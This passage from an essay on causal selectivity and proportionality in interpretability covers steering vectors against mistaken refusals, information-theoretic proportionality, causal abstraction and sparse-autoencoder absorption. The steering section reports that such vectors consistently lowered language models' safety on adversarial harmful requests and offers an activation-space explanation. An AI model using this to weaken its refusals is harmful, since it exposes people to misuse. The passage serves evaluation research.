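- A supervised steering vector results from adjusting a vector until the wanted replies become as likely as possible.
- Rank-1 representation fine-tuning combines the aims of the previous two methods.
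- Partial orthogonalisation finds one direction for mistaken refusal and another for justified refusal. It subtracts some of the overlap, much as in the example of formality and politeness, and then removes the resulting direction from the activations.

They trained each method on 256 examples and applied it to four instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the results below, training also included examples of the behaviour to preserve, such as refusals of harmful requests. Each cell gives the score before steering, followed by the range of Δ across the five methods.

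| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on ordinary harmful requests | Safety on adversarial harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84; +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.97; −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55; −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84; +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.88; −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60; −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68; +0.16 to +0.32 | 0.95; −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92; −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63; +0.09 to +0.18 | 0.92; +0.04 | 0.60; −0.16 to −0.10 |

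Steering made the models more willing to answer harmless requests, and in most cases it hardly changed their safety on ordinary harmful requests. But safety on adversarial requests fell in all twenty combinations of model and method. The worst case was the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.25. Steering mostly preserved general abilities, but the supervised steering vector cut Qwen's accuracy on MMLU from 0.62 to 0.33. This method also made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more often than before on a second, harder set of harmless requests.

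Goyal and Daumé repeated the experiment without examples of the protected behaviour in training, for the four methods that allow this, and got similar results. Partial orthogonalisation, which is designed to protect justified refusals, gave more balanced results but still lowered adversarial safety in every model.

The second task showed the same pattern. Steered models followed relevant passages more often, by 8 to 27 percentage points, and their accuracy without a passage changed by at most 7 points. But distracting passages misled them much more often. With difference-in-means steering, Qwen's accuracy on questions with a distracting passage fell from 25% to 4%, and Gemma's from 14% to 1%. The vector seems to have made the models rely more on any passage, relevant or not.

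To explain the drop in adversarial safety, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations for different kinds of request. Adversarial harmful requests lay much closer to harmless ones than ordinary harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will then also affect harmful requests that resemble them. The plots show only two dimensions of the activations at one layer, so the evidence is only suggestive.

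Part of the contrast may have a simpler explanation, which is that the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it starts near 1. If steering lowered the log-odds of a safe reply by 1 for every harmful request, a 97% chance of a safe reply would drop to 92%, but a 55% chance would drop to 31%. With difference in means, the scores of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on ordinary requests and from 0.55 to 0.27 on adversarial ones, which is roughly what a uniform shift would produce. Steering would then have the same underlying effect on both kinds of request, but the effect would be hard to detect on ordinary ones because the model started with a wide margin of safety. A uniform shift can't explain Gemma's results, however, because Gemma became slightly safer on ordinary requests and less safe on adversarial ones.

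### Choosing what to protect

One might object that no intervention changes only one thing. A vector that makes a model refuse a request also makes the reply shorter, with more apologies and fewer technical terms. If a selective vector had to change only one behaviour, no steering vector would be selective, and the ideal of one cause and one effect would be useless for comparing them.

Some of these changes needn't count as side effects. A refusal is shorter because it is a refusal, so the change in length results from the intended effect. The increase in age bias in Anthropic's study is different, because it did not result from the increase in gender bias. We can therefore limit side effects to changes that don't result from the intended one. That still leaves a practically unlimited number of behaviours that might change, so nobody can test them all.

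The objection is right that selectivity is always relative to a list of protected behaviours. Woodward's definition already allows for this by referring to a specified range of variables. This doesn't make selectivity arbitrary, because once we fix the list, whether steering changes anything on it is a matter of fact. But the choice of list can change which steering vector counts as more selective. In Goyal and Daumé's experiment with Qwen, the supervised steering vector did the least damage to adversarial safety and by far the most to general knowledge. It also badly damaged the model's fluency, and a model may score well on safety just because it can hardly write a coherent answer.

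The number of side effects also depends on how we divide them up. We could count the nine categories in Anthropic's test as nine behaviours or as one, social bias. Blanchard describes the same difficulty in medicine. Before Koch identified the bacterium responsible, doctors could reasonably have taken tuberculosis of the lungs, neck and spine for three unrelated diseases. Blanchard concludes that counting effects is not enough, because epidemiologists also consider how different the effects are from one another. They regarded nickel as a highly specific cause of disease although it causes two cancers, and unpasteurised milk as an unspecific one because it can cause diseases such as scarlet fever, tuberculosis and dysentery. By this standard, a vector that changes age bias and disability bias is more selective than one that changes age bias and arithmetic, even though each changes two behaviours.

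So far, the researchers who do the steering have mostly drawn up the list of behaviours to protect, using tests that were already available. Anthropic used benchmarks it commonly reports for its models. Goyal and Daumé chose one closely related behaviour for each task, and they call for benchmarks that list target behaviours along with the ones to protect. Others might choose differently. A company whose customers complain about refusals has reason to protect helpfulness, while someone at risk from a model's misuse would care more about adversarial safety.

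People who both choose the list of tests and tune the vector also have a conflict of interest. In the refusal task, Goyal and Daumé set the steering strength to maximise the gap between the model's compliance with harmless and with harmful requests. This is a sensible way to tune a vector, but it partly selects for good results on ordinary harmful requests. The adversarial tests, which weren't used for tuning, revealed the damage. A list is more informative if it includes some tests that the vector's developers haven't seen.

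Some items belong on the list because they should not change. Blanchard discusses an argument about bicycle helmets. People who wear them suffer fewer head injuries, but perhaps only because they ride more carefully. If so, they should also have fewer injuries to the rest of the body, which a helmet can't prevent. Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a negative control. Anthropic's immigration questions worked in much the same way for the abortion feature. If the feature affected only the model's stance on abortion, the model's answers to those questions should have stayed the same. They changed, which is a reason to doubt the feature's label.

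Failing one test on the list establishes that the intervention has a side effect, whereas passing them all shows only that the researchers detected no change with those inputs and that steering strength. In Goyal and Daumé's experiment, the average harm score of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary harmful requests rose from 0.03 to 0.07 when the model was steered with difference in means. The change was not statistically significant, but if it is real, steering more than doubled the average harm score. A larger sample would be needed to find out.

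Adding known adversarial inputs to the list, or tuning the vector on them, would help with those inputs, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the improvement may not carry over to new attacks.

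## Proportionality: describing the cause at the right level of detail

To assess a cause's range of influence and selectivity, we must first choose which of its possible states to distinguish. We could often describe the same cause in more or less detail by choosing different states. Proportionality concerns this choice.

In Yablo's example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at anything red, whatever the shade, and at nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet tile and she pecks. The tile was both scarlet and red, but "she pecked because it was red" seems a better explanation than "she pecked because it was scarlet". A listener who heard only the second explanation might conclude that Sophie would have ignored a crimson tile.

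*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* sets out Yablo's definitions, which make this precise by comparing a property with more specific and more general versions of itself. Red "screens off" scarlet because Sophie would still have pecked if the tile had been red but not scarlet. A property is enough for an effect if it screens off all its more specific versions, and it is required if no more general version screens it off. A proportional cause is both enough and required. Red is therefore proportional to Sophie's pecking, whereas scarlet is enough but not required, and "brightly coloured" isn't enough because Sophie ignores bright green.

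Yablo concluded that the tile's being scarlet did not cause the pecking at all. Woodward's minimal test is more lenient. Changing the tile from scarlet to cyan would have stopped the pecking, so its being scarlet counts as a cause, and proportionality is a standard for describing causes well. His condition (P) has two parts:

- (a) From the description of the cause, we can accurately learn the conditions under which the effect would be different.
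- (b) The description conveys nothing else, so the cause has no alternative states that make no difference to the effect.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, explains how each part rules out a different description of Sophie's tile. If "scarlet" means scarlet as opposed to any other colour, the explanation violates (a), because it wrongly implies that she would have ignored crimson. If we list every possible shade and Sophie's response to it, our predictions are all correct, but the list violates (b) because it distinguishes shades that she treats alike.

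### Turning the condition into a measure

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, match each part of (P) with a quantity from information theory. Part (a) corresponds to a small H(E|Ĉ), the uncertainty about the effect that remains given the cause. Part (b) corresponds to a small H(Ĉ|E), the uncertainty about the cause that remains once we know the effect. If Sophie pecks and we still can't tell which shade of red she saw, our description of the cause includes a detail that made no difference.

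These two quantities and the mutual information I(E;Ĉ) add up to the joint entropy, which is the total uncertainty about cause and effect taken together:

H(E,Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + I(E;Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E)

Proportionality is the share of this total that cause and effect have in common:

PROP = I(E;Ĉ) / H(E,Ĉ)

PROP is 1 if each state of the cause goes with exactly one state of the effect and the reverse, and 0 if the cause makes no difference. The rest of the total is the normalised variation of information:

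NVI = [H(E|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E)] / H(E,Ĉ) = 1 − PROP

Bourrat proposed using variation of information for this purpose in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*. He argued that earlier measures, which relied on mutual information, captured the range of a cause's influence but not how close cause and effect come to a one-to-one match. For example, suppose a dial has eight equally likely settings that produce four outcomes, two settings for each, while a switch has two equally likely settings that each produce a different outcome. The mutual information between setting and outcome is 2 bits for the dial and 1 bit for the switch, but only the switch has a one-to-one match.

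Gebharter and Eronen accept variation of information as a measure, but they qualify the argument for it. Dividing mutual information by the joint entropy gives PROP, which equals 1 − NVI. In the comparison above, PROP is 2/3 for the dial and 1 for the switch. So Bourrat's criticism applies to unnormalized mutual information, but not to every measure that uses mutual information.

To apply the measure to Sophie, suppose a researcher shows her scarlet, crimson, cyan and green tiles equally often. She pecks at the scarlet and crimson tiles and ignores the other two, so H(E) is 1 bit. The table compares three descriptions of the tile, with uncertainties in bits.

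| Description of the tile | Uncertainty left about pecking | Uncertainty left about the tile | I(E;Ĉ) | PROP | I(E;Ĉ)/H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shade | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red or not red | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

For the last row, Sophie certainly pecks if the tile is scarlet. If it isn't, one of the three remaining shades is red, so she pecks with a probability of 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Three quarters of the tiles aren't scarlet, so the average uncertainty is 0.69 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.31 bits out of a joint entropy of 1.5 bits, a ratio of about 0.21.

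The ratio in the last column is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that we remove by setting the cause. Gebharter and Eronen call it the specificity of the cause and take it to measure causal influence or control. A switch that fully controls two outcomes and a dial that fully controls eight both score 1, so the ratio differs from range of influence.

Describing the cause in too much detail lowers PROP but doesn't reduce control. A researcher who can choose the exact shade can make Sophie peck or not at will, just like one who can choose only between red and not red. But drawing the line in the wrong place does reduce control. If the researcher can only ask an assistant for "anything but scarlet", Sophie will still peck a third of the time.

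This difference may explain why Woodward later dropped part (b). The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had objected to it with an example in which a quantity Y equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. "Y was 6 because X was 3" hardly seems worse than "Y was 6 because X was 3 or 22". In Woodward's revised version, we should prefer explanations that capture more of the ways the effect depends on its causes. By that standard, naming the exact shade is as good as saying "red". Gebharter and Eronen point out that this amounts to replacing proportionality with the ratio in the last column.

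### Does proportionality favour the right level?

All three descriptions in the table cover the same four shades. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, considers a variable that doesn't cover them all, since its only states are scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so each state of the cause goes with one state of the effect, just as it does for the variable with states red and not red. Both variables satisfy (P), and we have no reason to prefer "red".

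The same trick works for any event. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour and would have crashed at any speed above 30. We can explain the crash by saying that the car was going faster than 30, or that it was going at 50 rather than 20. Both explanations satisfy (P), but the second leaves out whether the car would have crashed at any speed other than 20 or 50.

This argument succeeds against (P) as Woodward worded it, and PROP doesn't help. If the researcher shows Sophie only scarlet and cyan tiles, the scarlet-or-cyan variable scores 1, and so do all three descriptions in the table. If other shades appear, the variable has no state for them, so we can't compute its score. We can compare descriptions by PROP only after deciding which possibilities they must cover.

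Franklin-Hall suspects that defenders of proportionality tacitly assume that a cause must also be exhaustive, meaning that its states cover all the circumstances that could bring about the effect or its absence. This requirement rules out scarlet-or-cyan, but also "red", because Sophie might also have pecked if someone had tickled her, fed her or stimulated her brain with an electrode. The most exhaustive cause is therefore "red tile or tickling or food or electrical stimulation", as opposed to none of these. Similarly, ecologists could no longer explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. They would have to cite foxes or floods or hunters or influenza or earthquakes, which no ecologist does. She doesn't think a preference for stable relationships would exclude such causes either, because we could write the necessary background conditions into the variable itself.

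PROP has this problem too. Suppose half of the tiles are red and someone tickles Sophie half of the time, whatever the colour. She pecks if the tile is red or she is tickled. "Red or tickled" scores 1, but "red" scores 0.21, because she now pecks at half of the tiles that aren't red.

Blanchard replies that exhaustivity is valuable only for possibilities that exclude one another. A tile can't be both scarlet and crimson, so when we replace "scarlet rather than cyan" with "red rather than not red", we keep everything we knew and learn about more shades. But someone can tickle Sophie while showing her a red tile. If we replace "red" with "red or tickled or fed", we no longer know that changing only the tile's colour would have stopped the pecking, because she may have pecked at the food.

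Blanchard adds a principle that favours the explanation in terms of red. If changing one factor in a disjunctive cause would have altered the outcome, and changing the others would not, we should cite only that factor. Nobody tickled or fed Sophie, so preventing tickling or feeding would have made no difference, and we should leave them out. The principle doesn't require us to replace "red" with "scarlet", because if the tile had been crimson, changing it to cyan would also have stopped the pecking. Blanchard calls this principle "Specificity" but warns that it differs from Woodward's notion of the same name.

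In a footnote, *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* objects that the distinction between exclusive and compatible possibilities depends on how we word them. For example, replacing "red or tickled" with "red, or tickled without red" makes the two possibilities exclusive without changing the variable.

The objection doesn't seem to defeat Blanchard's reply. He requires the new possibilities to exclude every state of the original variable, including "not red", and being tickled without a red tile is one way for the tile to be not red. His main reason also applies to the new wording, because we still can't work out from "red, or tickled without red" what would have happened if only the colour had been different.

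A more serious limitation is that his argument covers only explanations of single events. He accepts that a list of all the causes of pecking is a good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck. Woodward has a separate reason to keep the causes apart when answering general questions. Blindfolding the pigeon would stop it from responding to red tiles but not to tickling, and we couldn't predict this if we had combined both causes into one variable. Together, the two replies explain why we shouldn't combine causes that we can change independently, and neither relies on a metaphysical theory of which properties are natural.

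But both go beyond (P), so Franklin-Hall is right that the condition isn't enough by itself. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* proposes a replacement based on causal feature learning, a method from machine learning for constructing variables out of detailed data such as the pixels of an image. We put two detailed states x₁ and x₂ in the same group if and only if

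P(E = e | do(x₁)) = P(E = e | do(x₂)) for every state e of the effect

For Sophie, this divides all possible hues into red and not red. More generally, a variable is proportional if each of its states has the same effect however it comes about, and no coarser variable has this property. Scarlet-or-cyan fails because red-or-not-red is a coarser version of it. The coarser variable is also more informative. If we know that changing the tile from red to not red makes a difference, we can deduce that changing it from scarlet to cyan does too, but we can't deduce the first from the second.

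This solves the problem of scarlet and cyan, but not the problem of tickling. If tickling is among the possibilities, "red or tickled" is more proportional than "red". According to the footnote, this result is acceptable, and Yablo's example may assume that nothing else is making Sophie peck. That seems a fair reading, but it means we have to choose the range of possibilities before asking which description is proportional.

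### How much detail can we give up?

Real causes rarely fall into groups with exactly the same effect. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a post on the Brains blog, Kinney and Lombrozo argue that we often have good reason to ignore small differences. Suppose that smokers of one cigarette brand are slightly more likely to get lung cancer than smokers of other brands. Someone who wants to avoid cancer can still ignore the brand and consider only whether to smoke. In computing, discarding some information to get a simpler description is called "lossy compression". Kinney and Lombrozo think people do this all the time when they reason about causes, though they knew of no study that had tested it directly.

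They criticize the account of proportionality in Woodward's book *Causation with a Human Face*, where a variable is better the more of the effect's dependencies it captures. They add that if we measure this by mutual information, ignoring any difference in risk between brands makes the description worse. They suggest using a measure from Kinney's earlier work instead, which is how much a person would pay, before choosing what to do, to learn how an intervention had set the cause. If the person would pay no more to learn the brand than to learn whether someone smokes, ignoring brands loses nothing of value to that person.

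In the comments on the post, Woodward replies that he had been thinking of cases where almost no information is lost. For example, the temperature and pressure of a thin gas preserve virtually all the information about its molecules that matters for its other thermodynamic properties. He agrees that people often sacrifice some proportionality for other goals, such as generalising more widely or saving memory and effort. But he doubts that there is a single correct way to make these trade-offs, and he asks how a theory should proceed if everyone makes them differently.

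The objection is convincing against Woodward's later account, but less so against PROP, which penalizes extra detail. Suppose that half of a population doesn't smoke and the rest smoke brand A or brand B in equal numbers. Lung cancer affects 1% of non-smokers, 15% of those who smoke A and 16% of those who smoke B. Distinguishing the brands increases mutual information by less than 0.0001 bits, so the detailed description is very slightly better by that measure. But PROP is higher for "smoker or non-smoker" (0.044) than for the description that also distinguishes the brands (0.032).

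But PROP can also favour a simple description when the detail is important. If the risk is 10% for brand A and 20% for brand B, PROP is still higher when the description leaves out the brand (0.042 against 0.035), although brand B is twice as dangerous. The difference may not matter to someone who will avoid cigarettes anyway, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator who could ban brand B. PROP gives every bit of uncertainty equal weight, whatever the consequences of being wrong. Kinney and Lombrozo are therefore right that the acceptable loss depends on what the description is for.

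### Higher-level and lower-level causes

Philosophers care about proportionality partly because of a dispute about the mind. A decision and the neural activity that realises it both seem to cause a person's behaviour, and philosophers disagree about whether the decision has any influence beyond that of the neurons. Yablo and others argue that the decision can be the more proportional cause, since the person would have acted the same way if slightly different neurons had been active.

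Gebharter and Eronen test this answer in a model with a higher and a lower level. A higher-level state can't change without a change at the lower level, but several lower-level states can realise the same higher-level state. They conclude that either level can be more proportional, and that we can't tell which without investigating the case.

One of their examples has the same structure as Sophie's four shades. When the effect has two states, like pecking and not pecking, the higher-level cause scores 1 and the lower-level cause 0.5. When the effect has a different state for each lower-level state, the scores are reversed. The higher-level cause can also score lower when the effect has only two states. If one of its states covers three of the four lower-level states, but the effect still divides those four into two pairs, its score falls to 0.21, as with scarlet or not scarlet.

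The higher-level cause is always at least as proportional as the lower-level one when differences in how it is realised make no difference to the effect. We then learn just as much about the effect from either level, so H(E|Ĉ) is the same for both. But the higher-level cause has fewer states to be uncertain about once we know the effect, so H(Ĉ|E) is smaller.

The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies think that most higher-level causes meet this condition. Gebharter and Eronen doubt it, because a tiny difference is enough to violate it. For example, one mental state might lead to another with probability 0.7 when one pattern of neural activity realises it and 0.69 when another does. They think the brain's complexity makes such cases very likely.

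However, this is weak evidence that lower-level causes are usually more proportional. A difference between 0.7 and 0.69 removes the guarantee, but ignoring it loses very little information, as in the example of the two cigarette brands. Gebharter and Eronen themselves construct a case in which the realisers have somewhat different effects and the higher-level cause still scores slightly better (0.023 against 0.017). They conclude that how often this happens is an empirical question.

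They argue that the higher-level cause being more proportional doesn't show that it has any influence of its own. PROP is symmetric because it depends equally on what we can learn about the cause from the effect and about the effect from the cause. Influence runs in only one direction, so they measure it by I(E;Ĉ)/H(E). In one of their examples, the higher-level cause is more proportional (0.085 against 0.069) but has less influence (0.158 against 0.195).

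By this measure, a higher-level cause can never have more influence than its realisers. Let A be the higher-level cause and X the lower-level one. X completely determines A, so once we know how X has been set, knowing A as well gives us no further information about the effect:

I(E;Â | X̂) = 0, and therefore I(E;Â) ≤ I(E;X̂)

Someone like Yablo could object that this is beside the point, because a cause that isn't proportional isn't really a cause. Gebharter and Eronen give two reasons to reject such a strict requirement. First, most effects have several causes that work together, and under this requirement we would have to dismiss all but the most proportional one. Second, the difference in proportionality between two candidates can be arbitrarily small, so it would be strange if one were a cause and the other weren't.

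Their result still allows higher-level explanations a more modest kind of independence. If X gives no further information about the effect once we know A, the two explanations are equally good by this measure, just as "red" gives us as much control over Sophie as the exact shade. We may still prefer the higher-level explanation for practical reasons, perhaps because it is easier to compute or applies to more cases.

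## Neurons, directions and subspaces: choosing the grain of a cause in a network

We can also describe a cause inside a language model in more or less detail. When a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, we could attribute the refusal to the exact activation at some layer, to a few neurons, to a direction in activation space, or to the model treating the request as harmful. Intervening on any of these might turn the refusal into an answer, so they can all pass the minimal test. But some of these descriptions include details that don't affect whether the model refuses, and others omit relevant details.

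In an invented example, a layer has two neurons. The first can be 0, 1 or 2, and the second can be 0 or 1. All six combinations are equally common, and the model refuses whenever the two values sum to at least 2, which happens in half the cases. The table compares five descriptions of the cause, with uncertainties in bits.

| Description of the cause | Detail that makes no difference, H(Ĉ\|E) | Relevant detail left out, H(E\|Ĉ) | PROP |
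|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons, exactly | 1.58 | 0 | 0.39 |
| First neuron only | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Second neuron only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Sum of the two | 0.92 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Sum of at least 2, or less | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is what we get by reading the activation along a direction, and the last row corresponds to a high-level variable such as "the model treats the request as harmful". In a real network, the candidates compare as follows:

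- **The full activation vector** includes the topic, the language and much else that has no bearing on whether the model refuses. It still leaves out the activations at other token positions, which later layers can also read.
- **A single neuron** has an exact value, most of whose decimals are irrelevant. It leaves out the many other neurons that carry the same information.
- **An attention head** is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its output is itself a vector, so it can carry irrelevant content as well, and it leaves out what the other heads contribute.
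- **A direction** combines many neurons into one number. It may distinguish degrees of harmfulness far above the point at which the model refuses, and it leaves out anything that doesn't lie along a line.
- **A subspace** consists of several directions. It can hold the loop of weekdays that Wurgaft and colleagues found, which a single direction can't, but it also includes points inside the loop that correspond to no day.
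- **A high-level variable** with two values leaves out the kind of harm. This makes no difference to whether the model refuses, but it may affect the reason that the model gives.

The order is only approximate. A neuron, for example, is just a direction that happens to lie along one axis of the activation space.

### Swapping activations to test a description

Causal abstraction tests whether a coarse description leaves out anything relevant. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The following example simplifies one of theirs.

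The task has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each of which is 0 or 1. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm for this has two intermediate variables:

B₁ = whether x₁ and x₂ are the same
B₂ = whether x₃ and x₄ are the same

It answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. The network has four neurons in the middle instead:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
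h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄),  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

It answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. To find out whether the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, we proceed in four steps:

1. We map groups of network states to values of the algorithm's variables. If (h₁, h₂) is (0, 0), B₁ is "same". If it is (1, 0) or (0, 1), B₁ is "different". We treat h₃, h₄ and B₂ in the same way.
2. We run the network on a base input, say 1, 1, 0, 1. The neurons are (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer is "no". A second input, the source, is 1, 0, 0, 0 and gives (1, 0, 0, 0). We copy h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base, which makes the neurons (1, 0, 0, 1), and the answer changes to "yes".
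3. We make the matching swap in the algorithm. B₁ becomes "different", as in the source, while B₂ remains "different", as in the base. They agree, so the algorithm also answers "yes".
4. We repeat this for other pairs of inputs.

The swap in step 2 is called an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, except that we now compare the result with the prediction of an algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the two agree:

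IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

In the example, all 256 pairs of inputs agree, so the IIA is 100%. If we had matched B₁ with h₁ alone and copied only that neuron, the IIA would have been 66%, because h₁ doesn't register cases where x₂ is larger than x₁.

In networks that learn from data, neurons rarely match an algorithm's variables so neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a network learned a version of this task. The experimenters found no grouping of neurons that matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations, so that the algorithm's variables corresponded to directions instead of neurons. Researchers usually find such a rotation with distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

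Geiger and colleagues start from an interventionist view of explanation like Woodward's. IIA tests one half of proportionality, whether the description leaves out anything relevant, although they don't present it as a measure of proportionality. If two states in the same group had different effects, some swaps would give the wrong output, so a high IIA is evidence that nothing relevant is missing.

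However, IIA doesn't penalize unnecessary detail. We could give B₁ three values by separating (1, 0) from (0, 1), and the IIA would still be 100%. An algorithm that copied every neuron would also score 100%. To find a proportional description, we have to look for the coarsest one that still scores 100%.

IIA has two other limits. The swaps use only states that some input produces, so they don't test what happens when a steering vector pushes the activation somewhere else. Researchers also usually compare only the most likely output, so a swap that lowered the probability of "yes" from 99% to 51% would count as no change.

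### Feature splitting and absorption

Ideally, an SAE learns one feature for each concept and so finds the right grain by itself. Researchers found early on that SAEs often fail to do this. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues studied two kinds of failure using the first letters of words, where it is easy to check which words fit the concept.

In feature splitting, the dictionary divides one concept among several features. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the test. A researcher trains a classifier to recognize words with a given first letter from the SAE's best features for that letter, then lets it use additional ones. If this improves its F₁ score by more than 0.03, the concept counts as split. (F₁ runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the right words and few wrong ones.)

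In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a narrower one does. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which stays inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word is active instead.

This happens because an SAE's training penalizes active features. If each active feature adds λ to the loss, activating both the "starts with S" feature and the "short" feature on the token "short" adds 2λ. But if the direction for "short" already includes the direction for "starts with S", the "short" feature can reconstruct the activation alone and add only λ. Training therefore favours a general feature that doesn't activate on tokens where a narrower feature already includes its direction.

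If the feature for S misses three words out of ten and other features fully make up for it, SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, reports 30% absorption. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* infers from its SAEBench results that absorption is high when an SAE uses few features at a time. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts and also measures a stricter kind called full absorption. Full absorption requires the main features to be practically inactive and a single other feature to account for at least 40% of the activation's component along the letter's direction.

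Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different error, in which specific concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared feature. They derive a formula for when this is cheaper than a separate feature for each:

λ > r²k / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of specific concepts present at once, and r is the size of the part that distinguishes each one from the rest of its family. The formula comes from comparing two totals. Separate features add a penalty of kλ, while a shared feature adds a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of r² for each concept. With k = 3 and r = 0.5, the shared feature has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.375. In artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 cases that Zhang and colleagues tested.

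These errors would affect control in different ways. If the dictionary split the concept of a harmful request among several features, switching off one of them wouldn't stop the others from causing refusals. If a feature for poison had absorbed part of a general feature for harmful requests, switching off the general feature wouldn't change the model's response to requests about poison. If poison and explosives shared a feature, we couldn't use it to change the model's response to one without also changing its response to the other.

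The formula also implies that a dictionary's grain depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ. With a different λ, the same model could appear to contain a different set of concepts.

### Many explanations of one network

There may be no single right grain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could check a vast number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, for example "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which of these the network used, and where.

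They first looked for circuits, or parts of the network that give the right answers without the rest. They found 85 perfect circuits, and on average there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logical operations. They also started from two algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

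Larger networks had more competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but this effect levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

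Some of this abundance is harmless. Adding a neuron that makes no difference to a working circuit may produce a second circuit that also works, and proportionality would favour the smaller one. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps are real rivals, and Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

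Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations of the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the more general result that if we allow any reversible map, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

The key assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activation. The activation then identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from it. After a swap, the map can select an activation that makes the network give the required answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only produces the output.

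Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Anna and Ben went to a café. Ben gave a coffee to", which a model should complete with "Anna". With non-linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA both before and after that point. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

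Even when only linear maps are allowed, they can connect things that are unrelated in the model, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Their example is a nonsensical rule in which the verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman".

In an invented example, an activation consists of two numbers (d, s). The model records the subject's gender in d, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but never uses it to choose the verb. It chooses "are" if s is positive and "is" if s is negative. A sentence about one man has the activation (−1, −1), and a sentence about one woman has (1, −1), so both get "is". Now we describe the activations with two new variables:

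z = d,  w = s − d

For the man, z is −1 and w is 0. If we copy z = 1 from the sentence about the woman and leave w at 0, we get s = w + d = 1, and the model outputs "are". The model appears to use gender to choose the verb only because of our choice of variables.

The researchers found such a map in a Pythia model and called the result a parasite feature. They found another in a more plausible case, two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, whereas adding 18 and 11 doesn't. Copying the absence of a carry from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81 instead of 91, and their map made changes of this kind possible. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model hardly depended on them for addition, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.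 The maps were also slightly more flexible than rotations. Rotations worked less well, although the researchers prove a similar result for them under stricter conditions.

One response, which Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable, is that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps us predict and control the network. This works well for control. The parasite feature for carrying is a cause of the model's answer by the minimal test, and someone who wants to change the tens digit can use it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model itself uses this feature when it adds.

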